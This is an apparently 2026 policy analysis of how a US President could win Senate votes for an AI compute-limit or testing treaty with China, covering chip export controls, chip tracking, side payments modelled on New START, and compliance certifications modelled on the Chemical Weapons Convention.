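The Trump administration has been less strict than Congress on chips. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, which is a generation behind its best chips, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. A month later the Commerce Department began considering licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The department granted some in May, but H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in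 the second quarter of 2026, and Nvidia stopped shipping the chip there in November. The administration sounds stricter on chipmaking machines. In June Secretary of State Marco Rubio called controls on them crucial to keeping the American lead.

### What the guarantee would cost

Senators' support for the three bills suggests that a treaty which loosened chip controls would lose many votes in both parties. A guarantee to keep the controls would not necessarily win as many, because some senators who demanded it would still vote no over other objections, as Helms did. A President should probably treat the guarantee as necessary for passage and expect to offer something more to the 11 Republicans whose votes the treaty needs.

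The guarantee would upset chipmakers less than it would have a year ago. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although Faisal reports that it still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. At the December hearing Banks suggested that Nvidia had gone from fighting his bill to supporting it. Chipmakers would worry more about the agreement's compute limits than about exports, since American companies that could no longer train large models might buy fewer chips. Makers of chipmaking equipment have more to lose from the guarantee, because a yearly certification would discourage any President from reopening the Chinese market to them.

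China is the hardest party to satisfy. It is already discussing the main parts of the testing agreement even though the controls are in force and Congress is tightening them, so it evidently does not insist on getting chips first. Adding the guarantee to the agreement would require nothing more of China.

The compute-limit agreement would require China to stop training large models and admit American inspectors. Easier access to chips or chipmaking equipment is one of the few large rewards the United States could offer in return. If the Senate ruled out easing export controls, the President could meet that condition in a day, but China might never sign. Negotiators would know this in advance, so the condition could keep a treaty from reaching the Senate.

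China's demand for American chips is uncertain. Weak sales of the H200 suggest that offering older chips would not secure much cooperation. Beijing might care more about the best chips, or about the equipment to make its own. But American hawks would probably be least willing to give up the equipment, since it would permanently end China's dependence on American chips.

A cap on training would weaken the case for export controls but not eliminate it. If neither country may train a large model, it matters less how many chips China owns, and supporters of a treaty could argue that the controls are unnecessary. But companies also use chips to run models, which the treaty allows, and a country with more chips can put AI to work on a larger scale.

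Export controls would also slow China's training of large models if it left the treaty. Suppose it then trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap. This would take about 11 days with 100,000 H100s, or about eight weeks with 20,000. Fewer chips would therefore give the United States more time to respond. Controls could not enforce the cap, since 1,000 chips could break it in about 11 days and smugglers could supply that many. A hawk could therefore support the treaty and still have a sensible reason to keep the controls.

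The most promising compromise is to keep the legal guarantee and drop the yearly test of effectiveness. The President could then truthfully certify that the treaty required no change to export controls, and separately license some chips for declared Chinese data centers that inspectors could visit. China would have to trust a promise that the next President could withdraw, but it could leave the treaty if the licenses stopped. The AI OVERWATCH Act would make this compromise harder. Its ban on top chips might expire around mid-2028, before the next President takes office, unless Congress extended it. Its 30-day window to block licenses for other chips would let hawks contest each one.

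### Whether chip tracking could serve both purposes

Another reply is that the conflict is smaller than it looks. Export officials want to know whether a chip has gone to China illegally, and treaty inspectors want to know where all the large clusters are. If a chip could transmit proof of its location, the same system might serve both purposes. Cotton's bill, which hawks already support, would then be an early part of treaty verification.

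Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to meet the bill's requirement: inspections of the site, statements from the company, and signals from the chip itself. The signals could work as follows. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that only it holds. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

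greatest possible distance ≈ 200 km × (reply time in milliseconds) ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is therefore no more than about 400 kilometres away. If smugglers had moved it to Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can't seem closer unless somebody has copied its key.

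The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the House version, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia already has tracking software called Fleet Intelligence, and on 30 November the company announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must adopt the software. Huang says in his written statement that the software helps detect smuggling but that no company can stop smuggling alone (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). At the hearing, he conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

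In a treaty that limits compute, tracking would be most useful for checking the required register of chips. Signals could confirm between visits that listed chips had not moved, so inspectors could spend their time looking for unlisted chips.

But the bill falls well short of what a treaty would need:

- It covers chips exported from the United States. It does not cover chips in American data centers, which China would want to count, or Chinese chips from companies such as Huawei, which the United States would want to count.
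- Location does not reveal use. A chip can sit exactly where its owner declared it and still train a banned model.
- Chinese developers can rent chips in other countries over the internet. Scott complained at the hearing that they were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Every one of those chips would pass a location check.
- The results would go to the American government or to an American company. China would want its own way to check them, and would fear that the same system could find its military computers or switch them off.

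Cotton's bill could make it harder to win China's agreement to a similar tracking system under a treaty if Beijing sees tracking as an American espionage tool. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had called for tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims legal expertise, points out that the House committee's version would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods of checking where chips are, including a "periodic" audit at the site. An operator who knew the date could move chips back before the audit. Random or very short-notice visits would prevent this. An American official might accept a company's written statement for export purposes, but neither government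 would rely on one from the other's companies.

A shared system would have to cover both countries' chips and give both governments the same results. It would also need an agreed limit on what the signals could reveal. Senators who like tracking because it applies only to chips sent abroad could withdraw their support if it were extended to American data centers. The technology for export tracking and treaty verification overlaps, but the hawks' support for Cotton's bill can't be counted as support for verification.

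### What would settle the question

The final text of the defence bill will show how much freedom a President would still have to license chips for China. Under the House committee's version of Cotton's bill, the Commerce Department would have to require chip tracking within a year of enactment. By January 2029, when the next President takes office, the system could have produced a year of data on how often it lost track of legitimate chips or missed smuggled ones.

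Nobody knows whether senators would accept looser controls in exchange for a verified cap, because they have never had to choose. A non-binding resolution, like the one the Senate passed before the Kyoto climate talks ended, could make them choose. Both governments would learn from the vote whether chips were available as a reward. A resolution that protected the controls without mentioning yearly certification would leave room for the compromise on licences.

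American diplomats could use the existing dialogue to ask Beijing whether it would accept a compute limit with export controls unchanged and, if not, which chips or machines it would want. A specific answer would be much more useful than general complaints about the controls.

The United States and China could test the tracking on a few thousand chips in a third country such as Singapore, with each chip replying to servers that both governments trust. A team would try to move some of the chips undetected. If both governments got the same results and caught nearly every move, treaty negotiators could start from a working system. If China refused to join a trial outside its own territory, it would be unlikely to accept tracking at home.

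## Promising investment in American computing

China could refuse to sign a treaty if the President guaranteed to keep export controls. Spending money at home needs no foreign government's agreement, and it has helped an arms control treaty pass the Senate before. In 2010 Barack Obama won the Senate's consent to New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, after promising more than $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads.

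A President could make a similar promise for AI, offering power lines, chip factories or government computers instead of warhead plants. It would probably work less well, because modernizing the nuclear arsenal left New START's limits intact, whereas new data centers could undermine a limit on compute. Private companies also already pay for much of what the government could offer.

### The nuclear bargain of 2010

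In December 2009, four months before Obama signed New START, 41 senators wrote to him linking their support to a fully funded plan for modernising the nuclear arsenal, as The Washington Times (2010) reported. All but one were Republicans, and together they had more than enough votes to block a treaty.

Obama sent New START to the Senate in May 2010 along with a ten-year plan that Congress had required. The plan proposed $80 billion for the weapons complex and $100 billion for delivery systems such as missiles and bombers, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Jon Kyl, by then the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, led the bargaining for more money. He denied setting a price, but said in August that the commitment he wanted could cost up to $10 billion extra (The Moscow Times' *U.S. Senator Sets Terms for Backing New START* (2010)). In November the White House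 offered another $4.1 billion, but Kyl stayed noncommittal, according to The Moscow Times (2010).

The updated plan, which the Congressional Record prints year by year, raised annual spending on the complex from $6.4 billion in fiscal 2010 to at least $9.4 billion in 2020. Ten years at the 2010 level would have cost $64 billion, so the plan's $85 billion total was an increase of about $21 billion before inflation. Only about $5 billion of that increase was added after the treaty reached the Senate, so the $85 billion greatly overstates what Obama paid for votes.

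### Who took the money and who voted yes

In mid-December the Democrats Daniel Inouye and Dianne Feinstein and the Republicans Thad Cochran and Lamar Alexander, all senior members of the Appropriations Committee, wrote to Obama supporting both the treaty and the money. They asked him to request the full amount in every future budget and to exempt it from any limits on non-defence spending. Four days later Obama promised to request the money and to consider it on the same basis as defence spending.

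The Senate consented on 22 December by 71 votes to 26. The roll call in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) shows that 13 Republicans voted in favour, including Alexander, Cochran, Bob Corker and Johnny Isakson, and that Kyl voted against.

Kyl bargained for the money and then voted against the treaty, much as Jesse Helms had won concessions in 1997 before voting against the chemical weapons treaty. Other senators supplied the votes. Kyl's bargaining still helped Obama, because wavering Republicans could see from it what a leading hawk thought the arsenal needed. Once Obama had met most of Kyl's demands, they could vote yes without looking careless about the arsenal. Isakson credited the amendments on missile defence and modernisation, according to the Congressional Record (2010). Another senator said he could call the treaty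 the "Missile Defense and Nuclear Modernization Act of 2010".

Home-state interest probably helped too. One of the plan's two big projects was a uranium processing plant planned for Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the state Alexander and Corker represented. But Alexander gave several other reasons for his vote, including inspections in Russia and the support of former Republican secretaries of state.

Nobody can show that the money decided the outcome. The treaty needed 65 of the 97 votes cast, and it would still have had 67 if Alexander, Cochran, Corker and Isakson had all voted no. But another three defections would have defeated it, and those are easy to imagine after the letter from the 41 senators.

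The promise was hard to enforce. Before the treaty could take effect, Obama had to certify under Conditions 11 and 13 of the resolution of ratification that he intended to modernise the bombers, missiles and submarines, and to request full funding for the Tennessee plant and a plutonium research building at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Kyl's amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2010), would have made the President certify that he intended to accelerate the design of both facilities. The final version added "to the extent possible". Under Condition 9, if Congress provided less than the plan called for, the President had 60 days to explain how he would make up the shortfall, and whether and why the United States should stay in the treaty.

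None of these conditions could make Congress spend the money or bind a later President. Obama wrote that his commitment would last "for as long as I am President". But in February 2012, a year after the treaty took effect, his budget delayed the Los Alamos building by at least five years, and the government later cancelled it. The United States stayed in the treaty. A senator bargaining over an AI treaty would have good reason to want the money appropriated before the vote.

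### What a President could offer for AI

Data center developers want electricity and quick permits, and so do the utilities and construction unions that would work with them. In December 2025 the House passed the SPEED Act, which would shorten environmental reviews for many kinds of large projects. A President could back a bill like that in return for votes for the treaty. But in July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up data center permits without asking senators for anything, which makes faster permits harder to trade for votes.

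Chip factories have a clearer link to particular states. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to subsidise them, and recipients included Intel in Ohio, Samsung in Texas and Micron in Idaho. A second round of subsidies would need an appropriation, but tariff relief would not. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips, except those that help build up the American technology supply chain (Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026)). He or a successor could widen that exception without a vote in the House.

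Defence computing most closely matches the 2010 bargain, because the government is the customer and members of the Armed Services Committee care about it. Tennessee would benefit again, since the Energy Department runs some of its largest computers at Oak Ridge. In October 2025 the department announced a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for its Argonne laboratory in Illinois.

Better security at AI laboratories would appeal to senators who worry most about China. Companies have less reason than the country does to want protection against a foreign intelligence service, so public money could fund security that they would not pay for themselves. Under the defence act for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon must develop security requirements for the AI it buys, and a President could offer grants for protection beyond those requirements.

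The table sorts these and some other possible payments by how they would probably fit the two example treaties.

| Payment | Who would value it most | Testing agreement | Compute-limit agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and permits for data centers | Cloud companies, utilities, construction unions | Fits | Conflicts, unless the sites only run permitted models |
| Money or tariff relief for chip factories | Chipmakers, senators from states with factories | Fits | Fits if inspectors track every AI chip produced |
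| Military and national laboratory computers | Armed Services members, states with laboratories | Fits | Conflicts if the sites are secret |
| Security at AI laboratories | China hawks, AI companies | Fits | Fits |
| Government testers and inspection equipment | National laboratories, senators worried about cheating | Fits | Fits |
| Priority for American chip buyers | Cloud companies | Fits | Fits, but is worth less |
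| Limits on what data centers add to electricity bills | Households and their senators | Fits | Fits |
| Compensation for cancelled data centers | Builders, chipmakers, host towns | Has no purpose | Fits |
| Excusing a favoured company from the treaty's rules | That company | Defeats it | Defeats it |

Compensation has a precedent outside arms control. When Congress ended tobacco quotas in 2004, it gave growers and quota owners about $10 billion over ten years and made the tobacco companies pay for it.

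### Priority for American chip buyers

The GAIN AI Act shows how quickly a side payment's value can change. Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the AI OVERWATCH Act, proposed the bill in 2025. It would have required chipmakers to fill American orders for advanced chips before selling them to China and other countries under an American arms embargo.

MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* pointed out that supporters worried about chips such as Nvidia's planned B30A, which was meant for the Chinese market but more powerful than the H100. Opponents disliked how the act would work. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued that buyers would value chips less if an American customer could take them at the last minute. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the act would restrict even older chips that posed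 no security threat.

David Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the act from the annual defence bill (Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025)). They kept it, and the Senate passed the bill by 77 votes to 20 in October. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports that the act was part of a package of supposedly noncontroversial amendments, so the vote is weak evidence of support for the act itself.

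The House's defence bill had no such provision (Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*, 2025), and in December negotiators left it out of the final text. Microsoft and Amazon had supported the act, while Nvidia and the White House had lobbied against it (Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*). As a side payment, it would have benefited large technology companies such as Microsoft and Amazon at Nvidia's expense.

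Much of the idea survived in a weaker form. The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires exporters to certify that the United States has enough of the chips and that making more for China will not take factory capacity from American users. The rule does not give American companies a right to buy the chips, though *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) described it as incorporating the core principles of GAIN.

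The OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to certify much the same thing to Congress before licensing exports of less advanced AI chips. If the act passes, American buyers will have much of what GAIN's supporters wanted, and a President will have little left to offer. A true right of first purchase would add only a little while Nvidia is shipping no H200s to China.

### Why computing is harder to offer than warheads

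New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, and the Senate's resolution referred to keeping the arsenal reliable at that level. Maintaining warheads doesn't increase their number, so Russia lost nothing it had bargained for when Obama agreed to spend more on the arsenal. Under a compute limit, the promised investment could buy the same chips the treaty restricts, and every data center a President promised would add to the country's capacity to break the cap.

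The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not forbid new data centers, so a President could promise monitored sites for running permitted models without violating its text.

Promising this investment is a problem because an owner could quickly switch a new site to training. At the rate estimated earlier, a new site with 100,000 H100s would reach the draft's cap in less than three hours. The nuclear complex was also partly a reserve, and Condition 9 mentions hedging against international developments. But producing and deploying many extra warheads takes months or years, which gives the other side time to notice.

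Some hawks would favor the investment because the extra chips would let the United States catch up quickly if China broke out of the treaty. That argument might win votes in the Senate, but China would want a reserve of its own, and then each country would have more to fear from the other and less time to react.

Negotiators could reduce the damage by capping each country's total number of chips, though a cap would also limit what the President could promise. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might help more. Scher and colleagues want mechanisms that distinguish running a model from training one, partly because these would permit more use of AI with fewer inspections. If they worked, a senator's state could get a data center and China could be fairly sure what the center was being used for. Until then, a President seeking a compute limit should offer security, inspection equipment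 or compensation before offering computing capacity.

The testing agreement has no such conflict, since it does not restrict how many chips anyone uses.

### Private money and local opposition

In 2010 no company was going to build a uranium processing plant for warheads, so only the government could give Kyl what he wanted. By contrast, companies are already building AI data centers. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together spent more than $350 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centers. That one-year total is over four times Obama's ten-year nuclear plan. In early December 2026 the data center company TeraWulf was planning to sell $5 billion of bonds for one site in Kentucky, according to the outlet that published Faisal. The nuclear plan grew by about the same amount during the bargaining over New START.

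Federal money on the scale of 2010 would therefore change little for a senator whose state is already attracting data centers. Private investment also makes a compute limit harder for that senator to accept, because the state could lose projects worth far more than the government would offer.

In some places, more data centers would be unwelcome. The city council of Chandler, Arizona, unanimously rejected one in December 2025, although the former senator Kyrsten Sinema had lobbied for it. Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers the same month. In February 2026, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to protect households from higher electricity costs caused by data centers. By late September, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on those costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us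 all'* (2026).

Hawley is among the Republicans whose endorsement would help most, and he would probably prefer lower electricity bills to faster permits. A President could offer him rules that make data centers pay for their own power. The rules would need little federal money and would be compatible with either treaty. Some voters might welcome the compute limit itself if it meant fewer data centers nearby.

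Any new spending will depend on Democrats, who will control both chambers from January and are promising hearings on AI (PYMNTS's *Democrats Plan AI Hearings as Nvidia Revives Chip Export Debate* (2026)). They may be reluctant to subsidise the companies they are questioning, but could more easily support money for government testers.

### Finding out whether money would win votes

The clearest evidence would be a letter like the one from 2009, in which a group of senators large enough to affect the outcome said what spending they wanted in return for an AI treaty. No such group appears to have written one. The 2010 vote on New START is little help in guessing who might sign. Of the 13 Republicans who voted for that treaty, only Lisa Murkowski of Alaska will be in the new Senate. John Thune and Roger Wicker, who both voted no despite the promised money, will also be there.

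A President's staff could learn a good deal by privately asking undecided senators to choose between packages. One might include laboratory security and inspection equipment, another a chip factory, and a third relief from electricity costs. The staff should also ask how each senator would vote without any package.

Whether new capacity can be added under a compute limit is partly a technical question, which the trial inspection described earlier could help answer. Meanwhile, American diplomats could ask Beijing how much growth in declared capacity it would tolerate, if any. If the inspectors failed or Beijing refused, a President who wanted a compute limit could not offer senators new data centers.

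## Certifying that China complies

A senator who expects China to cheat would probably want the President to certify that China is complying, or at least that the United States would detect it if China were not. Money for chip factories or power lines would not address that concern. The Senate considered several such certifications for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. It kept one that required yearly reports and struck three that the President would have had to make before the United States could join.

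A President could easily make similar reports about an AI treaty. But no President could honestly certify today that American intelligence would detect a breach of the compute-limit agreement, because a few dozen hidden chips could exceed its cap within a year. A President might be able to certify this honestly if the cap were much higher and there were a reliable count of China's chips.

### Yearly reports on each country

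The U.S. Senate's Condition 10 required a report every January on the countries that American intelligence monitored for chemical weapons. For each country, the President had to certify that it complied or describe the problem, its military significance and what the United States had done about it. The Director of Central Intelligence also had to tell the committees how confident the agencies were in each monitoring task. A bad report did not prevent the United States from joining the convention or require it to leave.

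Presidents have therefore been free to report unfavorable findings. In 2017, the U.S. State Department wrote that it could not certify that Iran, Russia or Syria was complying with the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has since certified that all three, along with Burma, are violating the convention, according to its *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024).

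Since 2021 the United States has said that it "cannot certify" China's compliance, which is weaker than certifying a violation. It is concerned that Chinese military scientists have studied toxins and drugs such as fentanyl, which have medical uses but could also serve as weapons. American diplomats raised this in November 2023, and China replied that it does not use fentanyl for law enforcement. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs maintains that the country has faithfully fulfilled its obligations.

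An AI treaty would probably produce the same stalemate, and sooner. Ambiguous research alone was enough to block China's certification under the earlier convention, even though that convention has a permanent inspectorate. Nearly all AI research is ambiguous, since the same chips and much of the same code serve both permitted and forbidden training. A President required to certify China's full compliance every year might be unable to do so in the first year, even without any evidence of cheating. If the President could instead report "cannot certify" and explain why, the treaty could continue.

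### Waiting for rivals to go first

Conditions 29 and 30, printed in full in the Congressional Record, would have kept the United States out of the convention until other countries acted. Under Condition 29, the President would have had to certify that Russia had ratified the convention and was complying with it, was making reasonable progress on an earlier agreement to destroy chemical weapons, had settled old disputes about its data, and was committed to giving up any chemical weapons capability. Condition 30 would have required China, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria and every country on the American list of terrorism sponsors to join first.

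The dates these countries joined show what effect the conditions would have had. OPCW's *States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention as at 16 June 2018* (2018) gives the dates in the table, and the State Department's 2024 report gives North Korea's status. The table includes Cuba and Sudan because they were on the terrorism list in 1997.

| Country | Condition | Date of joining | How long the United States would have waited |
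|---|---|---|---|
| China | 30 | 25 April 1997 | No time, as the United States joined the same day |
| Cuba | 30 | 29 April 1997 | 4 days |
| Iran | 30 | 3 November 1997 | 6 months |
| Russia | 29 | 5 November 1997 | 6 months |
| Sudan | 30 | 24 May 1999 | 2 years |
| Libya | 30 | 6 January 2004 | Nearly 7 years |
| Iraq | 30 | 13 January 2009 | Nearly 12 years |
| Syria | 30 | 14 September 2013 | 16 years |
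| North Korea | 30 | Still outside at the end of 2023 | More than 26 years |

Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican who supported the convention, argued in the Congressional Record (1997) that Condition 30 would let the most hostile governments decide when the United States could join. Under that condition, China would not have delayed US entry, but North Korea alone would have kept the United States out for a generation.

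The six months for Russia is probably an underestimate. RFE/RL's *Russia* (1997) reported that Russia's lower house, the Duma, postponed its vote the day after the Senate consented, saying that the country could not afford to destroy its weapons. The Duma approved the convention on 31 October by 288 votes to 75. In the meantime, the Arms Control Association's *Russia and Iran Join CWC; Membership Total Reaches 104* reported, Russia had no inspectors in the new organisation and no seat on its governing council. Those disadvantages gave Russia a reason to hurry, but would have mattered less if the United States had been outside too. Lugar expected Russian hardliners to use an American absence as their excuse.

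Ratification was also the easiest part of Condition 29 to meet. The State Department now says that Russia has an undeclared chemical weapons programme and never declared its whole stockpile. A President who knew this could not have certified Russia's compliance in any year. A President who only suspected it might still have signed the certification in November 1997, but senators would have learned little about Russia from it.

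In a treaty between only the United States and China, a demand that China ratify first would be mostly harmless, because neither country is bound until they exchange ratification documents. In a treaty with more members, requiring more countries to ratify first would be dangerous. If senators added Russia or North Korea, either government could keep the United States out by not ratifying.

A demand that China comply first would be much harder to meet. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each country submits its register of chips only after the agreement takes effect. If the President had to certify that China's register was complete before depositing the US instrument of ratification, China would have to reveal its chips before the United States had any obligations under the agreement. Negotiators could avoid this by having both countries exchange registers on the same day, before either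 ratified.

Even a completed declaration can be false. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and OPCW (2026) reported in February that Syria's declaration still had too many gaps and inconsistencies to be considered accurate and complete.

### One metric ton within a year

Condition 33 would have required the President to certify that compliance was "effectively verifiable". The Director of Central Intelligence would have needed a high degree of confidence that the agencies could detect one metric ton of chemical agent within a year of the violation, as well as patterns of smaller violations over time. The condition did not specify what level of confidence counted as high.

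Some senators who wanted this were thinking of China. Rod Grams, the Minnesota Republican who backed all 33 conditions, mentioned reports that China was selling chemical weapons components to Iran even though both countries had signed the convention. In a September 1996 letter reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997), Bob Dole asked whether American intelligence had high confidence of detecting violations and whether countries such as North Korea would take part. Dole endorsed the convention seven months later, although the answer to both questions was still no. Senators who now call high confidence essential might also settle for less if given other assurances.

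Lugar said in the Congressional Record that the United States would never be able to make this certification, because a determined country could probably hide a small programme. He also thought a ton was the wrong amount. Iran and Iraq had used tens of tons a month against each other without changing the course of their war, and Defense Department studies found that it would take several hundred to a thousand tons to seriously disrupt American military logistics. General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had testified that no single figure could be set, because the amount that mattered depended on the weather, the terrain, the troops' protection and other factors. He accepted that one ton could have a political effect, especially in a terrorist attack.

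A cheater would also have needed shells to hold the agent and soldiers trained to use them, so American intelligence would have had more chances to notice. Senators concerned about battlefield use could therefore have asked for a threshold hundreds of times higher, which a President might have been able to certify.

### How many hidden chips would matter

An AI version of Condition 33 would need the same three elements: an amount, a deadline and a level of confidence. The amount would have to be in chips, because a hidden training run leaves little else to find. At the rate behind the earlier examples, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so

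hidden H100s needed = size of the training run ÷ (10^15 × seconds before detection)

The table applies this to the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP and to a run a hundred times larger. Its figures are for chips running at full speed. Real training usually runs at less than half that speed, so a cheater would need at least twice as many chips.

| Time before detection | H100s needed for 10^24 FLOP | H100s needed for 10^26 FLOP | Power for the larger run |
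|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32 | 3,200 | 4 megawatts |
| 6 months | 63 | 6,300 | 8 megawatts |
| 3 months | 130 | 13,000 | 15 megawatts |
| 1 month | 380 | 38,000 | 46 megawatts |

Thirty-two chips fit in four servers, cost about $1 million and use about as much electricity as 35 American homes. Nobody could promise to find them in a country the size of China. If senators copied the one-year deadline from 1997 and kept the draft's cap, they would create a killer condition.

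They could reasonably ask for less, as Lugar did. DeepSeek-V3 took three times as much computation as the cap allows, so a hidden run that only just broke the cap might give China little that it lacked before the treaty. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be harder to dismiss. An AI condition built around that figure might say:

> Before depositing the instrument of ratification, the President shall certify that compliance with this treaty is effectively verifiable. "Effectively verifiable" means that the Director of National Intelligence judges the United States to have at least a 90 percent chance of detecting, within 90 days of their first use, undeclared AI chips in China equal in performance to 10,000 or more H100s. The Director shall lower the 10,000 H100 threshold each year to account for better training methods.

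In 90 days, 10,000 H100s could perform just under 10^26 operations. The last sentence is necessary because a ton of nerve agent is as deadly in 2030 as it was in 1997, but chips become more useful as developers learn to train with less computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that training becomes about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, about 370 H100s could do the work of 10,000 after three years. A treaty that slowed AI research would presumably slow this trend too, though nobody knows by how much.

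### Finding chips that China has not declared

Scher and Thiergart examined how the United States and China could check on each other if both were willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. They advise against relying on a search for secret data centers. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly the demand of 5,500 American homes. The world already has about 500 data centers with a capacity of more than 10 megawatts, and most of the electricity data centers use goes to work other than AI. A government could hide a cluster inside an ordinary data center, or perhaps power it with a reactor like those on warships.

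Some think a search might find sites with more than 50,000 chips. But a country could divide a large training run among, for example, 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. Google has already trained models across several data centers. If the split made the run 30 percent more expensive, a government would hardly notice the cost.

Splitting the chips among more sites would give inspectors more chances to catch China, which would help the President's case. Under the draft treaty, any undeclared cluster larger than 16 H100s is a violation, so inspectors need to find only one. Suppose, for illustration, that American intelligence has a 10 percent chance of finding any given site in a year, and that each discovery is independent of the others. The chance of finding at least one of 20 sites would then be 88 percent in a year, but only 41 percent in 90 days. If China hid 10,000 chips at two sites, the chance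 in 90 days would be 5 percent. Assuming independence makes detection look more likely than it would be, because a trick that hid one site would probably hide the others.

A search alone therefore could not satisfy the hypothetical condition. Scher and Thiergart propose counting chips instead, following each one from the factory to the data center. This is easier for new chips, since fewer than 20 factories made the most advanced ones when they wrote their paper. Inspectors would have to watch Chinese factories as well as those that supply American companies. Chips already in use are harder to count because there are millions of them and no central register has ever covered them.

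Suppose China owned AI chips equal to one million H100s. A 1 percent error in the count would leave 10,000 unaccounted for, the amount in the hypothetical condition. The count would have to be accurate to about 3 in 100,000 to rule out the 32 chips that could break the draft's cap in a year. Smuggling makes an accurate count harder, because neither government has a reliable record of how many chips reached China illegally.

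Devices on the chips could help by reporting the chips' locations. Scher and Thiergart expected new chips with secure location reporting to take at least two years to develop. A sealed add-on for existing chips might take one or two years to design and test, and another year to produce and install. But inspectors can attach it only to chips they have already found, and they also have to check how those chips are used, with the methods described earlier for declared data centers.

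These methods would still be useful even if they could not detect every violation. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. With 100,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes just under 12 days. If monitoring kept China's hidden stock below 1,000 H100s, the same run would take more than three years. That would give human sources more time to learn of the run and the United States more time to respond.

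They also warned that highly capable AI could undermine verification, for example by helping a country make advanced chips in a new way or break into monitoring equipment. AI has improved a great deal since they wrote, so this risk deserves more weight now. Such AI could also help inspectors, but it is hard to know whether it would help them more than a country trying to evade the treaty. A certification about verification could therefore go out of date quickly.

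### What a year's delay could cost

A year was a tolerable delay for a ton of nerve agent, which does not improve in storage. A hidden AI programme might improve a lot. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has found that the length of the software tasks they can complete doubles every few months. It measures length by how long the task would take a skilled person, and counts a model as able to do it if it succeeds half the time. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling takes 3.6 months. Then

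growth during the delay = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

Over a 12-month delay, the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles about 3.3 times, a tenfold increase. If a hidden programme started with models that could handle 20-hour tasks and kept up that pace, its models would be handling tasks of about 200 hours, or five working weeks, by the time American intelligence found out. With a 90-day deadline, the increase would be less than twofold.

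A hidden programme would probably be slower than this. METR's trend comes from companies that compete openly, hire from one another and keep buying more chips. A secret programme would have a limited stock of chips, and every purchase or new employee would increase the risk of exposure. The programme would also have fewer new ideas to copy if the treaty held elsewhere. With the same chips all year, it would depend on better methods, which would make those chips about three times as productive, by the estimate Scher and Thiergart cite.

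Hidden research is still a concern because the researchers could start with the best existing models and use them to speed up their own work. American companies would have stopped, so even slow progress might put China ahead. Task length is also a poor measure of military advantage. A tenfold increase in task length might change little on a battlefield, or it might include a decisive ability, such as breaking into an enemy's networks.

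The trend is best treated as a bad case to plan for. It is a good reason to set a deadline of months instead of a year, but senators cannot use it to judge how dangerous a particular delay would be.

### When a certification is political

Some people will argue that the exact wording matters little, because Presidents sign certifications when it suits them. The case of Pakistan partly supports this view. In 1985 Congress made aid to Pakistan depend on a yearly certification that the country did not have a nuclear explosive device. Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush kept certifying this through 1989, despite growing evidence of Pakistan's weapons programme, while Pakistan was helping the United States against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Bush stopped in 1990, after Soviet troops had left.

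A President can also refuse to certify for political reasons. In October 2017 Trump declined to certify the Iran nuclear deal to Congress, even though international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. The law allowed this because certification also required him to judge whether lifting sanctions was proportionate to what Iran had done.

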